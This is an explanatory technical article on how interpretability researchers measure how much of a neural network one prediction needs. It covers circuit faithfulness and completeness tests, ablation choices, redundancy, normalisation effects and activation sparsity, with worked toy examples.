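# How much of a trained network one prediction needs: sparse circuits, redundancy and attenuation tests

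## What it means for a prediction to need part of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what this arithmetic does. Researchers in the field often report that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for its response to a given input. They usually give the circuit's size, such as 26 attention heads, 200 neurons or 1.3% of the connections. These sizes are hard to compare, partly because researchers count different things and partly because "the network needs this part" has more than one meaning.

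### A network as a graph

Researchers represent the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, which are parts that an experimenter can remove separately, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Much of the work on language models uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each of its twelve layers contains twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position in the text separately. The whole network therefore has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

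A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers. Every head and MLP takes the running sum of all earlier outputs as input and adds its own output to that sum. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the same transformer can therefore be drawn as several graphs that describe identical arithmetic. One graph is a chain in which each layer feeds the next, and another connects every component directly to all later ones. Only the second lets a researcher cut the link between two particular components.

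After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. An image classifier similarly produces one logit for each label.

A circuit is a selected set of components or edges that researchers credit with a given behaviour or prediction. The rest of the network is its complement. Definitions differ on whether a circuit must be as small as possible. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the usual notion as the minimal subgraph that behaves like the whole model on a task, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that much of the literature doesn't claim to have found the smallest one. A published circuit may well contain unnecessary parts.

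The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave unfinished sentences about two people to GPT-2 small. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to somebody, but the text stops just before the name, so the natural next word is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. In any one sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because words other than the two names also receive some probability.

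The "Mary" logit alone has no natural zero point, because adding one to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that favours names in general would also raise the "Mary" logit without helping to choose between Mary and John. Subtracting the "John" logit cancels both effects. Probabilities are hard to compare for a different reason. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can mislead too, since it also grows when an intervention only lowers the logit of the wrong answer.

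Sometimes there is no obvious wrong answer whose logit to subtract, as when a classifier chooses among hundreds of labels. Researchers can then track the logit drop, which is the fall in the predicted answer's own logit after an intervention. Because logits have no fixed zero point, part of this drop may be a shift that all the answers share.

### Active, sufficient and necessary parts

"How much of the network does this prediction need?" can be a question about activity: how many components have a nonzero output on this input? It can be a question about sufficiency: how few components reproduce the output when the experimenter removes all the others? Or it can be a question about necessity: how many components must the experimenter remove before the output collapses? (Removing a component, in most of this work, means replacing its output with a reference value such as zero or its average.)

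Activity is the easiest sign of need to measure and the least informative. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations were nonzero. The circuit they found for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Most of what is active on an input can therefore be irrelevant to the prediction. A neuron that outputs zero on an input can also matter, because if it is usually active, replacing that zero with its average can change the answer.

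Tests of sufficiency and necessity agreed for the circuits in these sparse models. Performance survived when Gao and colleagues removed everything except the circuit, and it suffered badly when they removed only the circuit. The two tests are not guaranteed to agree in general.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and it breaks. Either throw alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one throw at a time would show no effect from either.

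Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that each output 1 when a picture shows a dog. A later component, C, adds their outputs and sets the logit for "dog" to 4 if the total is at least 1, and to 0 otherwise. As long as C stays in place, either A or B is enough to produce the full logit of 4, so removing just one of them leaves the logit at 4. Removing both brings it to 0. If there were ten copies instead of two, one would still be enough, and all ten would have to be removed to bring the logit to 0.

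Changing the rule inside C changes the answers:

| Rule in C | Active | Fewest that reproduce the logit of 4 | Fewest to remove for a logit of 0 | Logit after removing A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 if the total is at least 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 only if the total is 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 times the total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Activity is the same in all three rows, while the other counts vary independently. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first two rules an OR gate and an AND gate, and stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

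Mueller expected the additive rule in the last row, where each component makes its own measurable contribution, to be more common in real networks than true copies. In 2024 he knew of no demonstration of the pure two-rocks case in a large language model, though there was plenty of evidence for redundancy in a looser sense.

### What the percentage counts

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. That is 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position, the figure they reported, because each head in the circuit is used only at particular positions in the sentence. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which the experiments left running. When the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

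*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many because each component can feed every later one and each attention head has three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values, which determine which positions it reads from and what it copies.

Researchers also count finer units. In an image classifier, a common one is the channel, the map that a single learned filter produces across the picture. In a language model, they may count individual neurons. They may also train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and count those features. Or they may split the weight matrices into sums of simpler pieces, called weight components, and count those. *MechRL* (2026), which works with heads and MLPs, describes the level of detail as "a modelling choice".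 That seems right, though some choices fit the network's arithmetic much better than others.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the size of a circuit can depend on the units it is built from. An MLP expands its input into a long list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result into a shorter list. The researchers built circuits from the entries of the long list, which are the neurons, and from the entries of the compressed output. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the task of choosing a singular or plural verb to match a subject. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. With an improved method for scoring neurons, about 200 of them came close to passing the tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The team attributes the difference to the nonlinear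 function, which acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to give individual neurons distinct jobs, while nothing singles out the entries of the compressed output.

Comparing the percentage of edges that circuits keep in different models can be misleading when the models' graphs differ in size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. The circuits kept about 900 edges in Pythia-1b and about 3,500 in the smaller Pythia-410m, yet these were 9.1% and 4.4% of each model's edges. The percentage is higher for Pythia-1b because it has fewer layers and heads, so its graph has only 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581 for Pythia-410m.

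The same team found that a circuit's accuracy depends on what counts as "keeping" it. They measured accuracy both with only the edges their circuits had in common and with every edge that starts at the same components. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A circuit listed as a set of edges can therefore get most of its accuracy from unlisted edges.

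A circuit's size means little without the share of the model's behaviour that it recovers. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance. A stricter target would have meant larger circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

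### One input or a whole task

The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified form a task circuit, which is based on averages over many sentences built from 15 templates. Averaging hides a component that matters a lot on a few sentences and not at all on the rest. A single-input circuit describes one prediction and can differ between inputs. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a circuit of 257 neurons for that one prompt.

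Wu and Barez at first found that a circuit for the whole Mary-and-John task recovered roughly 65% of GPT-2 small's performance with a budget of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total. With the same budget, circuits for individual sentences recovered less than 50% on average. This is surprising, because one would expect a single sentence to need no more of the network than the whole task does. Wu and Barez attribute the gap mainly to the scores used to choose edges, which are noisy when they come from a single input. Averaging over many inputs removes much of the noise.

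They addressed this by generating several candidate circuits for each input and keeping the best. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on average. In an earlier trial on the benchmark's astronomy questions, the standard method had needed about 26% of the edges just to beat a random selection. The size of a known circuit is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient one, and a better search can lower it.

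### Why pruning is a different matter

Pruning is easy to confuse with circuit discovery because both find small networks inside large ones. Pruning permanently deletes weights to save memory and computing time, so the remaining network has to handle every input.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) showed that small image classifiers contain subnetworks, often 10–20% of full size or less, that match the full network's accuracy when reset to their initial weights and trained alone. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reported that pretrained language models contain many subnetworks on which a form of reinforcement learning works, and that choosing enough weights at random reliably yields one.

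Both results concern which parts of a network can learn. Results from pruning a finished language model also depend much on retraining, though such pruning seems closer to testing what a prediction needs. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better, and the intact model scored 5.47. Deleting 90% of the weights in one step with SparseGPT, an established method, raised perplexity to 1,514. When Jang and colleagues deleted weights gradually and kept training the ones that remained, perplexity was 11.60 with 90% deleted and only 19.67 with 99% deleted.

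The 99% figure is remarkable as compression, but retraining changed the surviving weights, so it does not show that the original model used only 1% of its weights for each prediction. The collapse at 90% without retraining also does not show that each prediction used most of the network, because different inputs may rely on different small parts that together cover nearly all of it.

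## How circuits are tested by removing or weakening their parts

Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing the network's activations during a forward pass and measuring the effect on the output. They have to choose what replaces the original activations, how to measure the output and what to compare the result with. These choices can change the same circuit's score from poor to excellent.

### The keep-only and knock-out tests

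The keep-only test measures sufficiency. The experimenter picks an output measure m, often the logit difference, and records it in three runs on the same input:

1. The intact network runs normally, which gives m(M).
2. The experimenter replaces the activation of every component in the graph with a reference value. This gives m(∅), the output that remains when no component responds to the input.
3. The experimenter replaces only the complement's activations, so the circuit has to do the work alone. This gives m(C).

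The faithfulness score is the share of the intact network's output that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The knock-out test measures necessity. It swaps the roles: the experimenter replaces the circuit's activations and leaves the complement running. Arora and colleagues put the result on the same scale and call it completeness:

completeness = (m(complement) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

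A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. When m is the predicted answer's logit, the same run also gives the logit drop, m(M) − m(complement).

When a component is removed, the components that took input from it keep computing, but they receive different inputs and may produce different outputs. The test therefore measures the rest of the network's response as well as the direct effect of losing the component.

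When a circuit is a list of edges, the experimenter must replace individual terms in the sum that each component receives as input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes the usual procedure. The experimenter first runs the model on a corrupted sentence, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet", and stores every component's output. The model then runs on the original sentence. Each component receives an earlier component's current output if the edge between them is in the circuit, and its stored output if the edge isn't. The same component can therefore send its current output to one later component and its stored output to another.

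Conversely, an experimenter can run the corrupted sentence and insert the circuit's activations from the original one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that this test is more lenient, because the original signal can travel along edges outside the circuit.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that five components determine a logit:

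logit = 10·max(a, b) + 4c − 3d + e

On one picture, a, b, c and d all output 1 and e outputs 0, so the logit is 10 + 4 − 3 + 0 = 11. Components a and b are redundant, since either one is enough to supply the 10. Component c raises the logit, d lowers it, and e adds nothing. If the experimenter uses zero as the reference value, removing all five gives a logit of 0, so each score is the logit divided by 11.

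| Intervention | Logit | Logit drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| Keep only a and c | 14 | −3 | 127% |
| Knock out a and c | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Knock out a, b and c | −3 | 14 | −27% |
| Knock out a, b, c and e | −3 | 14 | −27% |
| Knock out a, b, c and d | 0 | 11 | 0% |

The circuit {a, c} scores 127% in the keep-only test because the test removes d, a part that lowers the logit by 3. A score above 100% usually means that the circuit leaves out parts that lower the logit, so it doesn't show that the circuit is better. A score just under 100% can also mislead. Keeping only a gives a logit of 10, or 91% of the full value, but only because the effects of removing c (−4) and d (+3) nearly cancel.

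Knocking out {a, c} lowers the logit only to 7, because b still supplies the full 10. This test alone would suggest that a hardly matters. The two tests can differ even more. Keeping only {a, c, d} gives a logit of exactly 11, a perfect score, but knocking out the same three components still leaves a logit of 10.

Knocking out {a, b, c} lowers the logit by 14, from 11 to −3, because only the opposing d is still active. Also knocking out e changes nothing, since e already outputs the reference value. Also knocking out d raises the logit to 0, which reduces the drop to 11. A larger circuit can therefore produce a smaller logit drop, and the circuit with the biggest drop need not be the best one, since only {a, b, c, d} has perfect scores on both tests here.

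Real circuits can have similarly odd faithfulness scores. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong grammatical structure. In "After the politician signed the bill", for example, "the bill" could be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause. They built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70m. The circuit for this type of sentence had 65 features and a faithfulness score of 3.48, while a circuit for another type had 155 features and a score of 0.20. In the larger Gemma-2-2b, the corresponding scores were 0.23 and 0.07.

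Hanna and Mueller think that the circuit that scored 3.48 was missing many features that push towards the other reading, much as {a, c} is missing d. When they loosened the selection threshold, the score gradually approached 1, though not steadily, and it took many hundreds of features to get close. Their formula may also have contributed to the high score, because it averages one ratio per sentence, and a small denominator can make a ratio huge.

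*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a case like {a, c} in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. One comparison set of attention heads scored highly when the researchers kept only those heads and set the rest to zero. Removing the same heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests two explanations: redundancy, as with b in the toy network, and the removal of interfering heads, as with d.

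Some edges matter because they lower performance, and selection can easily miss them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* therefore ranks edges by the absolute size of their effect. Picking only the edges that help most would give a circuit that performs better but lacks the ones that lower performance.

Researchers treat scores outside the 0 to 1 range differently. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports negative scores unchanged because the sign shows that an intervention pushed the output below the baseline. Wu and Barez use a bounded score for single prompts, where extreme ratios are common.

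### Weakening a part instead of removing it

Removal is the end point of a gradual intervention. Attenuation moves an activation a part of the way towards its reference value:

a ← (1 − k)a + k·a_ref

At k = 0 nothing changes, and at k = 1 the parts are removed completely, which is ablation. In the toy network, attenuating {a, b, c} halfway (k = 0.5) gives 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, a drop of 7, which is half the drop from full removal. Attenuating a alone has no effect at any k, because b makes up for the loss.

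Intermediate values of k are useful when components respond unevenly. Suppose that b outputs 0.6 instead of 1. As k rises from 0 to 0.4, attenuating a lowers the logit from 11 to 7. After that, b is larger than a, and the logit stays at 7 until k = 1. Full ablation would show only the drop of 4, while the bend in the curve shows that another component took over at k = 0.4.

In other cases, the output barely moves at first and then falls steeply. This is a problem for methods that estimate a component's importance from the slope of the output at the intact activation, because the slope there can be zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* averages the slopes at five points between the corrupted input and the original one, a technique called integrated gradients. The resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from the single-slope method. Arora and colleagues applied integrated gradients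 to individual activations, using ten steps.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson use partial attenuation to search for circuits. In each trial they attenuate some edges by random amounts, keep others whole and remove the rest. They then raise or lower each edge's probability of staying in the circuit, depending on how the partial attenuation affected the model's error. In GPT-2 small, their method found a circuit of 385 edges for the Mary-and-John task. This was 52% fewer edges than in the smallest comparably accurate circuit from ACDC, an established method that tries removing edges one at a time.

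Mild attenuation usually leaves the network closer to its ordinary state than ablation does. But the choice of reference value still matters, and a value halfway between two ordinary activations may not be ordinary.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is simple and needs no other data, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there's no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. If a neuron's output always lies between 5 and 7, zero is a drastic change, and the network may break even though the neuron carried nothing important about this input. Sparse-autoencoder features are a partial exception. Hanna and Mueller argue that zero is a sensible reference for them because training makes a feature nonzero only when something departs from the average.

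Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they have in common. The average can still be a value the component never outputs, such as when a component that always outputs 0 or 1 is set to 0.5. In the toy network, if the idle e averages 2 on other pictures, mean ablation raises the logit by 2.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. The component really does produce the copied value, but that value can contradict activations elsewhere in the network. For example, one part of an image classifier may carry signs of a dog while another part, copied from a different picture, carries signs of a cat. The copied activation may also promote the other picture's answer. Many language-model experiments limit these contradictions by using closely matched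 inputs, such as "keys" and "key".

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Spoofing can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or push later activations into states that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the ablated part's activation with the constant that gives the lowest average error over a set of inputs.

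The argument for using the best constant is that zero, mean and resample ablation also insert a value that carries no information about the current input. That value is either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and the average error over several constants can't be lower than the error of the best one. Any extra damage from these three methods must therefore come from spoofing.

By this measure, most of the measured damage is spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task, the median component's importance under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its importance under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, those tested with optimal ablation had 62% lower error than those tested with mean ablation.

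Optimal ablation is impractical for search methods that try thousands of candidate circuits, because it has to fit new constants for each one. It also can't work on a single input, because the best constant for one input is the component's original activation, and inserting that changes nothing. Researchers who want to explain one prediction have to fit the constants on a wider set of inputs, and the answer will depend on which inputs they choose.

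*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean replacement as different doses of one intervention, some of them outside the model's normal range. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and acknowledge the objections that it can take a model outside its normal range and remove variation the model relies on. But they found that it gave much more complete circuits than resampling from matched inputs. This fits with what each method removes, because resampling from a matched input preserves everything the two inputs share, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it.

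A comparison in *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how badly a replacement value can mislead. The paper uses flyvis, a network trained to estimate motion, which has 604 types of connection and wiring that follows the anatomy of the fruit fly's visual system. Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the intact model's response to at least six of eight moving patterns, with roughly the right direction and strength.

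When Dhawan set the other connections to zero, no search succeeded within 60 connections in any of ten trained versions of the model. When connections were added in order of their individual importance, success took a median of 320 connections. When each removed connection instead carried its own average signal from the same video, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections.

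These circuits were misleadingly small. Only 3 of the 16 contained any path from the model's light-sensitive cells to its output. The averages differed from video to video, so the "removed" connections still carried information about what was on the screen. Dhawan's main analyses therefore took the averages from videos that showed motion in other directions.

Even without this leak, the replacement value affected which connections seemed important. Dhawan ranked all 604 connections three times, by the effect of replacing each one's signal with zero, with an average from the other videos, or with the signal from a contrasting stimulus. On average, only five to seven connections were in the top 20 of all three rankings. Importance estimates from slopes also depended on the kind of removal they were designed for. Estimates designed for averages from other videos had a rank correlation of 0.87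 with the measured effects, but estimates designed for zero had a correlation of only 0.13 with those same effects.

### How much the choices move a score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary-and-John task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole heads, which left many unlisted edges intact. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method. When they replaced the unlisted edges instead of whole heads, the median recovery rose to well over 100%.

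Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit specifies. The order of the names in the sentence and the number of sentences in each average also affected the score.

Some of the sensitivity came from whether the scores were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 137.5%, because the second sentence scores 200%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on their circuit.

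Scores also varied widely between sentences. For some sentences the recovered logit difference was tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. So a circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on many individual predictions, which is a serious weakness if the goal is to explain a single prediction.

Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a small attention-only transformer. Its edge-level score was much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, and it fell sharply when the test kept the circuit's edges only at the word positions the circuit specified. The drop suggests that important computation happened at other positions.

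The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing among three sports. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, although it had done far better under mean ablation. The original work was trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything needed for the answer, so this result doesn't refute it.

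Miller and colleagues argue that in such disputes there is often no single correct score, because different ablation methods test different things. Their example is a tiny transformer whose program is fully known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so a sufficient circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the edge.

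The same applies to the Mary-and-John circuit. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including whatever leads it to produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that in place and tests only the choice between the names. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation, and scores from different papers are often not comparable.

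### Comparing a circuit with random parts

Even a carefully defined score for a circuit has to be compared with the scores of other sets of parts. These sets must be the same size as the circuit, because removing more parts generally does more damage and keeping more parts generally recovers more of the output. In the toy network, knocking out {a, c} lowers the logit by 4, while the average drop over all ten possible pairs is 1.4. Knocking out c and the idle e also lowers the logit by 4.

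Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, two from hand-programmed models and four from trained transformers. The strictest version of their necessity test checks whether, after the circuit is knocked out, the damaged model's performance on each input is still related to the intact model's. If it is, some relevant information survived outside the circuit, even if performance fell.

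Shi and colleagues also tested whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. They added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the path's edges. They used many such measurements as a baseline for the effect of removing an edge that doesn't matter.

The two hand-programmed circuits passed all three strict tests, which covered sufficiency, necessity and unnecessary edges. Of the four others, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed two, the Python documentation circuit passed one, and the Mary-and-John circuit and a circuit for comparing years passed none. Still, the circuits were far from random collections of edges. They seem to contain much of the right machinery, with some parts missing and others superfluous. In two of them, removing 20% of the edges had little effect.

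A circuit can outperform random sets of parts and still perform poorly. In a separate test on flyvis, Dhawan kept only the cell types that biologists associate with motion detection and counted how many of eight motion-sensitive cell types retained their preferred direction. This selection outscored all 20 random selections of the same size in 35 of 50 trained models. But the random selections almost always scored zero, and the biological selection reached the target of six in only 4 models.

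Wu and Barez found a related problem with knock-outs. They compared several methods of finding circuits for exam questions, and the methods differed clearly in the keep-only test. But whichever circuit they removed, the rest of the model scored close to random. If removing almost any selection of that size breaks the model, a large drop in score is little evidence that the selection was a good one.

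A control can also match the size of the disturbance. Replacing an activation changes the network's running sum by some amount, and any change of that size might disrupt a sensitive layer. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this on 50,000 photographs. For each of the larger processing blocks in MambaVision, an image classifier, they calculated the change that mean ablation makes, then scrambled it across the channels. The scrambled change had the same size and location but was unrelated to what the block had computed.

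In the smallest version of the model, real ablation of one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the average drop from the scrambled change was within 0.05 points of that. Most of the damage therefore came from where the disturbance landed rather than from the loss of the block's content. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled change, so the control can detect lost content.

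Testing the MambaVision blocks one at a time missed what they did jointly. Removing every block of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together, while scrambled changes to the same blocks compounded much less.

### How normalisation distorts a logit drop

Transformers contain layers that rescale the running sum to a standard size by dividing it by a number proportional to its magnitude. One of these layers comes just before the logits. Removing a component usually shrinks the sum, so the layer divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a zero-sum arrangement, in which a larger contribution from one component reduces the weight of all the others.

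Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for the effect of removing an attention head from the last layer, where nothing but this rescaling can compensate for the loss:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the logit is 11 and a head directly adds 0.5 of that. If the divisor doesn't change, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.22 − 0.51, a drop of only 0.29. If S/S′ is 1.05, the change is 0.55 − 0.525, so the logit rises by 0.025 even though the head supported the answer. A change of a few percent in the divisor can hide the head's contribution because the divisor scales the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of it.

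Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one such head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been adding to it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation after a head is removed, and changes in other components' outputs for the rest.

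Multiplying every logit by the same positive number also multiplies the difference between the right answer's logit and a rival's, but it doesn't change the order of the answers. Kousar and Zia therefore also recorded the rank of the right label. Some MambaVision blocks had small specific effects on the right label's probability but not on its rank, which suggests that removing those blocks changed the model's confidence more than its evidence for the answer.

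Researchers can also freeze the normalisation by storing the divisors from the intact run and reusing them after the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small while looking for backup components, whose contribution grows when others are removed. Freezing raised the score for detecting them from 0.941 to 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling had therefore been obscuring the apparent backups, by inflating every other component as well, and had not created them.

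A frozen run is itself artificial because later components receive inputs that normalisation would ordinarily have rescaled to standard size. It isolates the effect of losing a component's own contribution, while an ordinary run measures what the network would output without that component.

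## How many neurons and weight components one input uses

How many neurons are active on one input depends largely on the function that each neuron applies to its incoming total.

### Exact zeros and near zeros

A neuron that uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its incoming total unchanged when that total is positive and outputs exactly zero otherwise. Squared ReLU, which a few recent language models use, also squares the positive values.

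Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, counted these zeros because they wanted to save memory during training by not storing them. In Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia language model with 8 billion weights and squared-ReLU neurons, an average of 92.73% of the neuron outputs were zero. The share hardly varied across 256 batches of text, and the lowest was 91.76%. In a much smaller model, Modded-NanoGPT, the share started at about 50% and rose quickly to 82% during training. Random weights would be expected to give a share near half, since the incoming totals are then as likely to be negative as positive.

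In Nemotron-H-8B, about 7% of the neurons account for everything these layers contribute on a typical token. Different tokens activate different neurons, so the other 93% are not redundant.

Most current language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU, which turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03. They also multiply two signals together in each MLP:

output = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

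x is the layer's input, and the matrices W_u and W_g each produce one number per neuron. The smooth function σ is applied to the second number, called the gate, and ⊙ multiplies the result by the first number to give the neuron's output. W_d then maps the outputs back to the width of x. An output can be tiny but is almost never exactly zero, so counting nonzero outputs would give close to 100% on every input. Researchers instead measure how many of the small outputs they can set to zero before the model gets worse.

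### How much silencing a model tolerates

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the activations with the largest absolute values in a layer until those values added up to a chosen fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. If five neurons output 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and −0.4, the absolute values sum to 10. With p = 0.9, the first three are kept and the other two become zero, a sparsity of 40%.

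The team applied the same p to every MLP in a model, tried a range of values, and measured average accuracy on nine question-answering and text-completion benchmarks. They defined critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives some of their results for models before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

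| Model | Neuron outputs silenced | MLP inputs silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.6% | 34.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 50.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 44.4% | 28.1% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 51.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 54.1% |

Larger models generally tolerated more silencing. This trend was less regular in the Qwen models, which the team attributes to the uneven way their depth and width grow with size. Training also mattered, since instruction tuning raised the share of neuron outputs that could be silenced from 74.1% to 84.1% in Gemma3-27B but lowered it from 71.2% to 59.8% in Qwen2.5-3B.

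Critical sparsity also varied with the task. In LLaDA-8B, which writes by gradually filling in a masked text, it ranged from about 51% on one benchmark to 83% on another. A single percentage for how much of the network is active therefore doesn't show this variation.

Some models skip most of their neurons for each token by design. Qwen3-30B-A3B divides each MLP into 128 smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them, so each token uses about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion weights. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the individual experts tolerated about as much silencing as ordinary MLPs do.

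Critical sparsity is a kind of keep-only test that sets the silenced activations to zero and measures benchmark accuracy. Average accuracy is a lenient measure because it can stay the same while many individual answers change. But the rule for silencing neurons uses one threshold for all layers and depends only on activation size, so a better choice of neurons might allow more silencing. The team therefore regards its figures as lower bounds.

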